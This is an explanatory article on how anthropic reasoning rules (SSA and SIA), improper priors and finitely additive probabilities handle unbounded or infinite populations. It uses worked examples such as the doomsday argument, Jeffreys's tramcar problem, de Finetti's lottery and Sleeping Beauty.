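# Non-normalizable priors and divergent expectations in hypotheses with unbounded or infinite populations

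## Observers, priors and expected value: the basic notions

Some hypotheses set no upper limit on the number of observers, and some imply that the number is infinite. An observer here is any being whose existence and evidence count when someone reasons about their own place in the world. Such hypotheses arise in cosmology, in theories of a spatially infinite universe, and in philosophy, when people ask what someone can learn from the mere fact that they exist, or what one good act is worth if infinitely many other lives exist regardless.

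Reasoning under uncertainty usually relies on probabilities that sum to one and on expected values, which are averages that weight each outcome by its probability. Both involve sums, often with infinitely many terms, and an infinite sum may have no finite total. A prior is non-normalizable if its weights have an infinite total, because they then can't be rescaled to sum to one. An expectation is divergent if the weighted sum grows without limit or changes with the order of its terms.

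### Priors, posteriors and normalization

Bayesian epistemologists study how strongly people should believe things, and they express strength of belief as a number between 0 and 1, called a credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms. The first is that credences in a set of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities must be non-negative and sum to one. The second is that when new evidence arrives, a person should set their credence in every possibility that conflicts with it to zero, then multiply the other credences by a common factor so that they sum to one. The credences before the evidence are called the prior, and those after the update are called the posterior.

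A coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, with a prior of 1/2 on each. Before the toss there are four possibilities: the 0.4 coin lands heads (credence 0.2) or tails (0.3), and the 0.6 coin lands heads (0.3) or tails (0.2). If the coin lands heads, the credences in both tails possibilities drop to zero, which leaves 0.2 and 0.3. These add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives posteriors of 0.4 for the 0.4 coin and 0.6 for the 0.6 coin.

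Dividing each weight by the total is called normalization. It works on any list of non-negative weights with a finite, positive total. For example, weights of 1, 3 and 4 become probabilities of 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2. Some infinite lists can also be normalized. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, so halving each one gives probabilities. But a list that assigns weight 1 to every positive integer has no finite total, so it can't be normalized. Statisticians call a prior of that sort improper.

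Infinite lists also need a rule for adding probabilities. Under finite additivity, the probability that one or the other of two exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this to an infinite sequence of exclusive events. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, the first heads comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ. By countable additivity, it comes on an odd-numbered toss with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3.

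Countable additivity, which extends the addition rule to countably infinite sets of mutually exclusive possibilities, is controversial. Bruno de Finetti imagined a fair lottery with one ticket for every positive integer. If every ticket had the same positive credence, the credences of enough tickets would add up to more than one, so each ticket must get zero. But countable additivity then gives a credence of zero that any ticket wins, even though one is certain to win. De Finetti concluded that countable additivity fails here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others defend the rule and try to explain away this apparent counterexample.

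### Expectations and infinite sums

The expectation of a quantity is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, compares rules for counting observers using a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. The expected number of people is 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 1,000 = 505, although neither outcome produces that number. Expected utility is the same calculation applied to utilities, which are numbers that measure how good each outcome is.

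With infinitely many possible outcomes, the calculation becomes an infinite sum. Mathematicians define the value of such a sum as the number its running totals approach. For 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, the running totals are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. They approach 1, so the sum converges to 1. A sum diverges if its running totals don't approach any finite number. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … diverges because its running totals grow past every bound, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … diverges for the same reason, even though its terms shrink towards zero. The sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … diverges because its running totals alternate between 1 and 0.

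Some infinite sums converge to a value that depends on the order of their terms. The sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to about 0.693. If the same terms are reordered so that two negative terms follow each positive one, the sum becomes 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + … and converges to half as much, about 0.347. Bernhard Riemann proved that the terms of such a sum can be reordered to converge to any chosen number. The positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity, so there are always enough positive terms left to bring the total above the target and enough negative terms left to bring it back below. Repeating these two steps makes the sum converge to the target, because the terms shrink towards zero and the overshoots shrink with them.

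Sums of this kind are conditionally convergent. A sum that still converges when its negative terms are made positive is absolutely convergent and has the same total in every order. The possible outcomes of an act have no privileged order, so a conditionally convergent sum doesn't give the act a unique expected value.

### Beliefs about one's own place in the world

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world as a whole is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with a story from John Perry, who followed a trail of spilled sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he did not yet believe "I am making a mess". The entry pairs this story with an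 example from David Lewis, in which two gods know every fact about their world, including that one of them lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which god he is.

Conditionalization, the update rule above, does not settle how self-locating evidence should bear on beliefs about the world. Updating on the impersonal fact "someone sees a red light" in place of "I see a red light" can give the wrong result. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, illustrate this with a case adapted from Ruth Weintraub. There are three people and a fair coin. On heads, one of them sees a red light and two see green; on tails, two see red and one sees green. Someone who sees red surely has evidence for tails, at odds of two to one. But "someone sees red" is true either way, so updating on it changes nothing.

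So the number of observers has to matter somehow. Two rules for counting them dominate the discussion, and both take their names from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) captures the idea that a person should reason like a random draw from all the observers who exist:

1. Divide each world's prior probability equally among all the observers in it.
2. Set the share of every observer whose evidence differs from one's own to zero.
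3. Rescale the remaining shares so that they sum to one.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) differs only at the start:

1. Give each observer in a world the whole of that world's prior probability.
2. Set the share of every observer whose evidence differs from one's own to zero.
3. Rescale the remaining shares so that they sum to one.

In effect, SSA multiplies a world's prior by the fraction of its observers who share one's evidence, while SIA multiplies it by their number. The two rules give different results when populations differ, but the same result when every world has the same population, as in the red-light case, where both give two-to-one odds for tails.

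Isaacs and colleagues show this with three worlds, each with prior 1/3. World 1 contains one person, in a black room. World 2 contains one person, in a white room. World 3 contains two people in a black room and one in a white room. You find yourself in a black room and know nothing else about your position.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| SIA, total for black-room observers | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |
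| SIA, posterior | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| SSA, total for black-room observers | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9 |
| SSA, posterior | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |

Under SIA the totals already sum to one, so the rescaling changes nothing. Under SSA they sum to 5/9, and dividing by 5/9 gives 3/5 for world 1 and 2/5 for world 3. SIA favours world 3 because it assigns that world's full probability to each of the two black-room observers there. SSA favours world 1 because it splits each world's probability among everyone in it, so the person in world 3's white room gets a third of that world's probability. Under SIA that person doesn't affect the black-room shares.

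SSA's answer therefore depends on who counts as an observer. Suppose the white room in world 3 held an ant. If ants are observers, the probabilities are still 3/5 and 2/5. If they aren't, every observer in world 3 is in a black room, and the two remaining worlds get 1/2 each. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. SIA avoids it here because you already know that you aren't an ant.

### The doomsday argument

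The best-known dispute between the rules concerns the future of humanity. Brandon Carter and John Leslie argued that people should raise their estimate of the chance of early human extinction based only on their place in the order of births. Olum illustrates the argument with round numbers. About 60 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion, if humanity dies out soon, or 200 trillion, if it lasts. Under SSA, the chance of having any particular birth rank is one divided by the total, so your rank is a thousand times more likely if the total is small. Someone who initially gave the short future a 1 per cent chance should therefore raise that to about 91 per cent.

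SIA cancels the shift. The long future contains a thousand times as many people, so under SIA the fact that you exist at all favours it by a thousand to one. Your birth rank then favours the short future by a thousand to one. For a total population N, the calculation is

posterior ∝ prior × N × 1/N = prior,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The credence in early extinction goes back to 1 per cent. The steps of the SIA rule give the same result directly: once your evidence includes your birth rank, exactly one observer in each world matches it, so both priors get multiplied by one.

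Both rules have consequences that are hard to accept. Isaacs and colleagues describe a doomsday device with a known one-in-a-million chance of going off. If survival would mean a population billions of times larger, a person who follows SSA should be nearly certain that the device will go off. Olum describes a case in which humanity firmly resolves to settle space on a huge scale if a nearby star turns out to have exploded. Under SSA, the resolution makes the explosion less probable, even if it has already happened and its light has not yet reached Earth.

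SIA gives trillion-to-one odds to a theory whose universe holds a trillion times as many observers as its rival's, before anyone has run an experiment. Olum accepts that consequence if the two theories were about equally likely before SIA was applied. Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, rejects it, objecting that nobody starts out thinking a future spread across the galaxy is 10²⁰ times likelier than extinction by 2100.

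The cancellation is still in dispute. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) split the evidence of a reasoner called Alice into two parts: that someone with exactly her memories exists, and that she is the one "selected" from everyone who does. Since her memories include her birth rank, only one place in the order of births could be hers, so the chance that she exists doesn't grow with N. The selection step then contributes a factor of 1/N, and nothing cancels it. If they left the rank out of her description, a factor of N would appear, but learning the rank would remove it and leave the 1/N. They therefore disagree with Olum about the selection step. Without it, Alice's existence and rank leave the prior unchanged, except for ruling out totals smaller than her rank. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) argues that any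 view other than SIA must accept the doomsday argument, and the account of Brewer and colleagues is consistent with that claim.

If the paper is right, avoiding the doomsday argument means multiplying by headcount. That is harmless while the headcounts have a ceiling.

### Infinite expectations, infinite worlds and unbounded value

Infinity can enter these calculations in three ways, which are easy to confuse partly because the word "infinite" is used for all three.

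The expected population can be infinite even if every possible world is finite. Suppose world n contains 2ⁿ observers and has prior probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The prior probabilities sum to one, but the expected population is 2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. If all these observers share your evidence, those terms are also the SIA weights. Their sum is infinite, so they cannot be rescaled into probabilities, and SIA yields no posterior distribution. Under SSA, the posterior is the same as the prior because everyone in each world shares your evidence.

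An actually infinite world raises a different problem. According to Lacki, several physical theories predict a universe of infinite extent, among them the open and flat universes of conventional cosmology. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* compares the hypothesis that a person in such a universe lives on a planet with the hypothesis that they are a "Boltzmann brain", a brain that forms by chance out of fluctuations in nearly empty space. If space is infinite, both hypotheses imply infinitely many observers with exactly that person's experience. The fraction of observers used in SSA is then infinity over infinity, and the count used in SIA is infinite under both hypotheses. The evidence therefore can't favor either hypothesis, even though there are only two and their priors sum to one. Isaacs and colleagues assume finite worlds in their main discussion for this reason, and note that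 cosmologists call the unsolved infinite case the measure problem.

Infinite worlds also cause problems in ethics. If the total welfare in the world is infinite, adding ten happy lives does not change the total, so a theory that ranks acts by total welfare cannot rank adding them above not adding them.

Finally, expected utility can diverge even when the population poses no problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* tabulates a game in which a single gambler wins 2ⁿ dollars with probability 1/2ⁿ. Each possible prize adds one dollar to the expectation, so the expected utility is infinite for someone who values every extra dollar equally. There is one gambler however the coin falls, so SSA and SIA assign the same probabilities, and these sum to one. The expected utility diverges only because the value of the prizes is unbounded. A cap on utility would make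 it finite, but SIA's weights would still diverge in the worlds of 2ⁿ observers, because those weights don't depend on utility.

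## Priors that do not sum to one

Someone who knows nothing about the size of a population may want to give every possible size the same probability. No countably additive probability distribution can do this over infinitely many sizes, because equal positive probabilities would add up to more than one and probabilities of zero would add up to zero, as in de Finetti's lottery.

Near-uniform distributions have the same problem. If the probabilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to one, their running totals approach one, so at least 99 per cent of the probability lies at or below some number N. Every proper prior over population sizes therefore assigns low probability to populations above some size. Some philosophers accept this, including Dorr and Arntzenius (2016). In *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, they doubt that anyone can make good sense of an "unbiased" prior over infinitely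 many possibilities, and they prefer priors that explicitly favour simple theories, as universal priors do.

Harold Jeffreys, the geophysicist whose *Theory of Probability* (1939) shaped modern Bayesian statistics, suggested giving scientific laws of complexity m a prior such as 1/2ᵐ, because those weights have a finite total. For unknown quantities, though, he used weights whose total is infinite, and many statisticians still do.

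### Improper priors in statistics

Two improper priors are common for an unknown whole number n. The flat prior gives every n a weight of 1. The 1/n prior, also called the scale prior, gives n a weight of 1/n. The weights sum to infinity in both cases.

The flat prior and the 1/n prior each express a kind of ignorance. The flat prior doesn't change if every number shifts by the same amount. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2019) note in *Improper vs finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities* that it is the only set of weights on the integers with this property, apart from a constant factor. The 1/n prior treats orders of magnitude alike, so it gives about the same weight to the range from 100 to 200 as to the range from 1,000 to 2,000.

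The infinite total is often harmless because Bayesian updating uses only the ratios between weights. If the evidence makes large values improbable enough, the updated weights have a finite total, so the posterior is an ordinary probability distribution. In *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2010), a former student of Jeffreys wrote that Jeffreys required no justification for a flat prior beyond a sensible posterior.

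Improper priors also reproduce estimates that statisticians trust for other reasons. Suppose a survey counts 80 animals, and each animal had a 40 per cent chance of being counted. A standard estimate of the population is 80/0.4 = 200. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) points out that the posterior mean under the 1/n prior is also exactly 200.

### The serial-number problem

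Jeffreys discussed a puzzle in which a traveller arrives in an unfamiliar town and sees a tramcar numbered 100. The town numbers its tramcars from 1 upwards, and the traveller has to estimate how many there are.

If there are n tramcars and the traveller was equally likely to see any of them, the probability of seeing the observed number, r, is 1/n when n is at least r, and zero otherwise. With a flat prior, this gives weights of 1/n for n = r, r + 1, r + 2 and so on. Their total is still infinite, because removing the first r − 1 terms from 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … removes only a finite amount, so the weights cannot be normalized to give a posterior.

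Capping n doesn't help much, because the answer then depends on the cap. With a flat prior up to a cap M, the posterior median is close to √(rM), where r is the observed tramcar number. If r is 100, a cap of one million gives a median of about 10,000, and a cap of 100 million gives about 100,000.

The 1/n prior leaves weights of 1/n², which have a finite total. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, give the result as

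P(n > x | r) ≈ r/x.

Setting this to 1/2 gives a median of about 2r, or 200 tramcars. The probability that there are more than 2,000 is about 5 per cent. A cap of one million or 100 million would hardly change these figures.

With a flat prior, seeing a second tramcar is enough to make the posterior proper. Suppose the traveller sees number 60 as well as number 100. A town with n tramcars has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the probability of seeing this pair is 2/(n(n − 1)). Since 1/(n(n − 1)) = 1/(n − 1) − 1/n, the sum of 1/(n(n − 1)) from n = 100 onwards telescopes to 1/99. The posterior therefore has P(n > x) = 99/x and a median of 198.

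The table shows how the weights fall off for large n, with r as the largest number seen.

| Tramcars seen | Flat prior | 1/n prior |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1/n: no posterior | 1/n²: median about 2r, infinite mean |
| Two | 1/n²: median about 2r, infinite mean | 1/n³: median about 1.4r, finite mean |
| Three | 1/n³: median about 1.4r, finite mean | 1/n⁴: median about 1.3r, finite mean |

Two of the proper posteriors have an infinite mean. The traveller can be 95 per cent sure that the town has no more than 2,000 tramcars even though the expected number is infinite.

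During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers of many captured tanks. Their estimate for August 1942 was 327 tanks, while conventional intelligence estimated 1,550 and German records showed 342. In the doomsday argument, a person has only one birth rank and can't draw another at random, so SSA yields no normalizable posterior from a flat prior over the total number of humans. SIA doesn't help, because multiplying by the number of humans gives large totals even more weight.

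Ecologists meet the same difficulty when they catch animals, mark them, release them and trap again. In *Examining posterior propriety in the Bayesian analysis of capture-recapture models*, Gopalaswamy and Delampady (2016) studied the basic model, in which every animal has the same unknown chance of capture. With a uniform prior on that chance, the flat prior on population size gives a proper posterior exactly when there is at least one recapture, while the 1/n prior gives one even without recaptures. They were responding to advice that ecologists should routinely use the 1/n prior, and pointed out that switching priors can make the posterior proper but doesn't supply the missing information about the capture rate.

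### What an infinite total leaves undefined

In *Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018), Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist argue that even an improper posterior can carry information. They use Alfréd Rényi's theory, in which conditional probabilities are basic and the total weight may be infinite. The traveller who has a flat prior and has seen one tramcar can't give a probability that n is at most 200. But the weights from 100 to 1,000 have a finite total, so the traveller can say that if n is at most 1,000, there is about a 30 per cent chance that it is at most 200. This is useful, but it answers a narrower question than the traveller asked.

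Comparing hypotheses is harder because the result can depend on an arbitrary constant. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal credence. The first gives the town exactly 150 tramcars, and the second leaves the number n unknown, with weights c/n for some positive constant c. After the traveller sees tramcar 100, the first hypothesis has a likelihood of 1/150. The second has c times the sum of 1/n² from 100 onwards, which is about c/100. The odds for the second hypothesis are therefore about 3 to 2 if c = 1 and about 150 to 1 if c = 100. Requiring the weights to sum to one would fix c for a proper prior, but here their sum is infinite for every positive c.

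Robert and colleagues criticize Jeffreys for treating such ratios as infinite when they are undefined. Jeffreys mostly avoided this problem in practice by giving a proper prior to the quantity under test and reserving improper priors for quantities that appear in both hypotheses, where the constant cancels. This doesn't work when only one hypothesis has an unbounded population size.

### Giving up countable additivity

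De Finetti kept the total at one and gave up countable additivity instead. Each integer and every finite set of integers has probability zero, while the set of all integers has probability one. Finite additivity allows this because it only requires probabilities to add up over finitely many disjoint sets.

Unlike an improper prior, a finitely additive probability can assign a value to an infinite set such as the even numbers. The natural value is 1/2, the limit of the fraction of even numbers among the first N integers, but this limit depends on the order in which the integers are counted. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié construct growing sets that contain roughly n² even numbers and n odd ones. Every integer is eventually included, but the proportion of even numbers approaches one.

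A strict notion of fairness rules out any value. In a fair lottery, relabelling the tickets shouldn't change the probabilities. Pruss (2022) shows that the even numbers then can't have a probability at all:

1. Some relabelling turns the even numbers into the odd numbers, the multiples of 4, or the even numbers that aren't multiples of 4. All four sets must therefore have the same probability q.
2. The even numbers consist of the last two sets, so q = 2q, which means q = 0.
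3. The even and odd numbers together make up all the integers, so 2q = 1, which contradicts step 2.

A fully fair lottery can therefore assign probabilities only to finite sets, which get zero, and to sets that leave out finitely many integers, which get one.

Another objection concerns betting. Someone who gives every ticket probability zero should be willing to promise, for nothing in return, to pay a dollar if a given ticket wins. If they make this promise for every ticket, they are certain to lose a dollar. Stewart and Nielsen (2021), in *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle*, report de Finetti's answer that coherence only rules out sure loss from finite sets of bets, and that extending it to infinite sets assumes what is in dispute. Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, argues that a slightly more general betting framework can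 accommodate the lottery.

### Two random integers

The fair lottery causes problems even without bets. Suppose someone draws two positive integers from independent fair lotteries, tosses a coin to choose one of them, and shows it to you. A tie has probability zero, so before you look, the chance that you'll see the smaller number is 1/2. The number turns out to be 8,000,000. Only finitely many positive integers are that small, and a finite set has probability zero, so you become certain that the hidden number is larger. Any other number would have had the same effect, so you knew before looking that you would become certain you had seen the smaller number, even though your credence in that was only 1/2.

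Pruss (2015) extends the puzzle to a hundred tickets, shuffled and revealed one at a time. At each step the next number is almost certain to be larger than those already seen, so the tickets should come out in ascending order. But a random shuffle almost never puts a hundred numbers in ascending order.

### Conglomerability

These cases break a rule called conglomerability. A partition is a set of mutually exclusive possibilities, one of which must be true. A probability P is conglomerable in a partition if, for every event A, P(A) lies between the lowest and highest values of P(A | E) as E ranges over the partition. (If there is no lowest or highest value, the limit of the range takes its place.) So if A would have probability one whichever member of the partition you learned was true, it must have probability one now.

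In the two-integer case the possibilities are the numbers you might see. Each has probability zero, so a defender of finite additivity could question the conditional probabilities. A classic example due to the mathematician Lester Dubins avoids this complaint. Toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, choose the integer n with probability 1/2ⁿ. If it lands tails, choose an integer by a fair lottery. You see only the integer. Then

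P(heads and n) = 1/2 × 1/2ⁿ and P(tails and n) = 1/2 × 0 = 0.

Every integer has positive probability, and each one makes heads certain. Yet the initial probability of heads is 1/2.

Suppose we are comparing a theory that gives a proper distribution for some whole number with a rival that gives a finitely additive uniform one. Any observed value will refute the rival, even if the rival is true. Stewart and Nielsen describe this kind of case as reasoning to a foregone conclusion. It can also lead to a guaranteed loss in betting. Suppose a fair coin determines which theory is true, with heads selecting the proper distribution. A person who sells a bet that pays one dollar on heads for 50 cents before seeing the number, and buys it back for a dollar afterwards, loses 50 cents however the coin landed.

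Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane give an upper bound on the failure of conglomerability in *The extent of non-conglomerability of finitely additive probabilities*. They split any finitely additive probability into a countably additive part and a purely finitely additive part, and show that the failure can be no larger than the weight of the second part. In Dubins's example that weight is 1/2, and the initial and later probabilities of heads also differ by 1/2, so the failure is as large as the bound allows.

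A probability is conglomerable in every countable partition exactly when it is countably additive, so anyone who insists on such conglomerability must accept countable additivity. *What is the plausibility of probability?* (2015) insists on it and calls non-conglomerability absurd. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015) replies that some quite natural judgements are consistent and non-conglomerable, and that nobody should rule them out in advance.

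The best argument on de Finetti's side concerns partitions with uncountably many parts, such as the points on a line. Stewart and Nielsen explain that, under the theory of conditional probability that de Finetti and Dubins developed, countably additive probabilities also fail conglomerability in some of these partitions. Requiring conglomerability in every partition would then exclude even the uniform distribution over an interval, which nobody wants to give up. Kolmogorov's standard theory avoids these failures, but its conditional probabilities have anomalies of their own. The argument makes countable additivity seem a less natural place to stop, but it doesn't remove the foregone conclusion in Dubins's example, because ordinary conditioning is enough to produce it.

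### Dominance in Savage's framework

Finite additivity also causes problems for choice. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility, with probabilities and utilities both derived from those preferences. As Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) note, anyone who uses his theorem must accept finite additivity and abandon countable additivity.

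Li shows in *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* that someone who follows Savage's axioms will sometimes violate strict dominance by failing to prefer an act that is better than another in every state of the world. The axioms imply that any event with positive probability contains events of every smaller probability. A single state can't be divided, so its probability must be zero.

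Now let the states be the positive integers. Act f yields a utility of 1/n in state n, while act g yields zero in every state, so f is better in every state. But f yields more than 0.001 in only finitely many states, which together have probability zero, so its expected utility is at most 0.001. The same argument works for every smaller positive threshold. So f has an expected utility of zero, and the person is indifferent between f and g.

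Li proves that this happens for every set of preferences that satisfies Savage's axioms over countably many states. For uncountably many states, the proof needs an extra axiom of set theory. *Savage Without Monotonicity* lists assumptions that would block the conflict, including countable additivity, an explicit dominance axiom, and limits on the available acts or outcomes, so the conflict doesn't arise for expected utility in general. Savage wanted every set of states to have a probability, but anyone who adds countable additivity while keeping the rest of his theory must give that up.

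### Infinitesimal probabilities

Another proposal gives every ticket the same infinitesimal probability ι, a positive quantity smaller than 1/k for every whole number k. Mathematicians have constructed consistent number systems that contain such quantities. In the last example, f would have positive expected utility, because its first state alone contributes ι, so the person would prefer f to g.

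The obvious objection is that the probabilities don't add up consistently. In lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the assumption is that adding ι once for each positive integer gives one. There are as many odd numbers as positive integers, so the odd numbers should also have probability one. The same is true of the even numbers, so the total should be two instead of one.

Defenders reply that the sum should depend on more than how many terms can be paired off. They define infinite sums so that it also matters which tickets are included, and the odd and even numbers can then each have a probability of 1/2, give or take an infinitesimal. But this makes the probabilities depend on the labels again. If the balls numbered 4, 8, 12 and so on are renumbered 2, 4, 6 and so on, their combined probability rises from about 1/4 to about 1/2.

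Infinitesimals don't solve the two-integer puzzle either. After you see the number k, the chance that the hidden number is no larger than k is kι, which is still infinitesimal, so whatever k is, you end up almost certain that the hidden number is larger.

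## How counting observers can leave no probability distribution

The flat prior has an infinite total before any evidence arrives. Under SIA, the total can become infinite even when the prior sums to one and every possible world is finite, as in the earlier example of worlds with 2ⁿ observers. This happens when the prior expected number of observers who share your evidence is infinite.

### The finite-expectation condition

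Suppose there are countably many possible worlds. World w has prior probability P(w) and contains k(w) observers who share your evidence, where k(w) is always finite. SIA gives

P(w | your evidence) = P(w) k(w) / E, where E = Σ P(v) k(v).

The sum runs over all worlds v, so E is the prior expected number of observers with your evidence. If your prior assigns positive probability to a world with at least one such observer, E is greater than zero, and SIA yields a posterior if and only if E is finite.

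If E is finite, dividing the weights by E normalizes them. If E is infinite, SIA still fixes the ratio between the probabilities of any two worlds, so a posterior would have to equal P(w) k(w) times some constant, but no constant makes these probabilities sum to one.

Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, use this formula for human histories of different lengths. Barlow (2024), in *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers*, derives the same rule within standard probability theory. Barlow assumes an upper limit on the number of observers, but remarks that most of the arguments also work without one if the expected number is finite.

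If everyone in every world shares your evidence, the formula also gives the probability that you are the first observer in your world. Each world has exactly one first observer, so the probability is 1/E. When E is infinite, every position would have to have probability zero, as every ticket does in de Finetti's lottery.

### A proper prior with no SIA posterior

Let world n contain n observers, all with your evidence, and give it a prior probability of 6/(π²n²), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the prior sums to one. The self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies each probability by n, which leaves weights of 6/(π²n). These are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum is infinite, so they can't be normalized into a probability distribution.

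The prior itself looks tame, since it gives a probability of about 99.9 per cent to worlds with at most 1,000 observers. Excluding all worlds with more than N observers makes the SIA weights normalizable, but the result depends on N:

| Largest world allowed (N) | Prior chance of at most 1,000 observers | Expected number of observers | Chance of at most 1,000 after SIA | Median after SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
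| 1 million | 99.9% | about 9 | 52% | about 750 |
| 10¹² | 99.9% | about 17 | 27% | about 750,000 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 99.9% | about 140 | 3% | about 7.5 × 10⁴⁹ |
| No limit | 99.9% | infinite | undefined | undefined |

The worlds with more than a million observers have a combined prior probability of less than one in a million. Two people could easily disagree about whether these worlds are worth including, and after SIA that disagreement would matter more than everything else they believe about the population.

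Simple population models can produce priors with tails this heavy. Kopf and colleagues mention, without endorsing it, a model in which a population grows exponentially until a random disaster destroys it. If the growth rate is g and the disaster rate is d, the probability that the total ever born exceeds x falls roughly as 1/x^(d/g), and the expected total is infinite unless d is greater than g. For example, it is infinite if the population grows by 2 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent annual risk of disaster. Physical limits would eventually stop real growth, but the answer then depends on where those limits are assumed to be.

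A prior that falls as 1/nˢ is proper if s is greater than 1. SIA multiplies this prior by n, so the posterior exists only if s is greater than 2, and its mean is finite only if s is greater than 3.

A little uncertainty about the prior is also enough to make SIA fail. Suppose someone is almost certain that there are exactly 1,000 observers, but assigns a probability of one in a trillion to the prior above. The expected number of observers is then infinite, so SIA yields no posterior. A calculation with a cutoff at 10¹⁰⁰ observers might not reveal the problem, because the heavy-tailed prior would get only about one part in 10¹³ of the SIA weight.

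### Sleeping Beauty with unlimited awakenings

Philosophers mostly discuss this failure through the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga introduced to them in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her on Monday only. On tails they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2 and "thirders" answer 1/3. If each awakening counts as an observer, SSA gives 1/2 and SIA gives 1/3.

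According to Winkler's *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, the thirder view has become dominant. Jacob Ross argued that the usual arguments for it support the general rule that Beauty's credence in a hypothesis should be proportional to its chance multiplied by the number of times she would wake if it were true. This rule is SIA applied to awakenings instead of observers.

A commenter on *Breaking the SIA with an exponentially sleeping beauty* describes a version that researchers could run one toss at a time. They wake Beauty once and toss a coin. Each time it lands tails, they double the total number of awakenings and toss again, stopping at the first heads. Beauty wakes 2ᵏ times if there are k tails, which has a chance of 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. A halfer gives three tails a credence of 1/16. The general thirder rule gives every k the same weight, as in the example of worlds with 2ⁿ observers. Beauty therefore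 has no posterior unless she gives up countable additivity, as Bartha does for infinite fair lotteries.

In other versions, the answer doesn't even converge as the cutoff rises. *The Ultimate Sleeping Beauty Problem* asks how likely it is that the number of coin flips was even. Before counting awakenings, the probability is 1/3, since the chance of n flips is 1/2ⁿ. Suppose that n flips lead to 3ⁿ awakenings. The SIA weights are then (3/2)ⁿ, so the largest few terms dominate any finite sum. With a large cutoff on the number of flips, SIA gives "even" a probability of about 60 per cent if the cutoff is even and about 40 per cent if it is odd.

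### What birth rank restores

Learning your birth rank, r, can make the posterior normalizable again, because it cancels SIA's factor of n, as in the doomsday argument. Kopf and colleagues show that the posterior is then the prior restricted to totals of at least r and rescaled. This works for any proper prior that gives those totals some probability.

With the 1/n² prior and a rank of 60 billion, the median total population is about 120 billion, but the expected total is still infinite. SSA divides by n as well, which leaves weights of 1/n³, a median of about 85 billion and a mean of about 120 billion. The table shows how the weights fall off under other priors:

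| Prior | SIA alone | SIA and birth rank | SSA and birth rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n³ (proper) | 1/n²: infinite mean | 1/n³: finite mean | 1/n⁴: finite mean |
| 1/n² (proper) | 1/n: no posterior | 1/n²: infinite mean | 1/n³: finite mean |
| 1/n (improper) | constant: no posterior | 1/n: no posterior | 1/n²: infinite mean |
| Flat (improper) | n: no posterior | constant: no posterior | 1/n: no posterior |

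So when SIA makes a proper prior non-normalizable, conditioning on birth rank can make it normalizable again, but under SIA it can't normalize a prior that was improper to begin with. Under SSA, the 1/n prior gives a finite total because of the extra division by n, just as it did for the traveller who saw one tramcar.

J. Richard Gott, who devised his own version of the doomsday argument, used the 1/n prior without SIA's extra factor of n. Kopf and colleagues note that Gott's posterior is normalizable but has an infinite expected population. They also think it would be more natural to apply the 1/n prior to histories before anyone takes their own existence into account. On their analysis, the weights after updating on birth rank would then be 1/n, which cannot be normalized, so there would be no posterior.

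Olum objects to the prior itself. Gott had used it to predict how long the Berlin Wall would last, and suggested limiting lifetimes to 10⁵'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years to make the prior's total finite. With that limit, the prior probability that the wall would last between one year and 100,000 years is about one in a million, and nobody would have believed it was that low when the wall went up.

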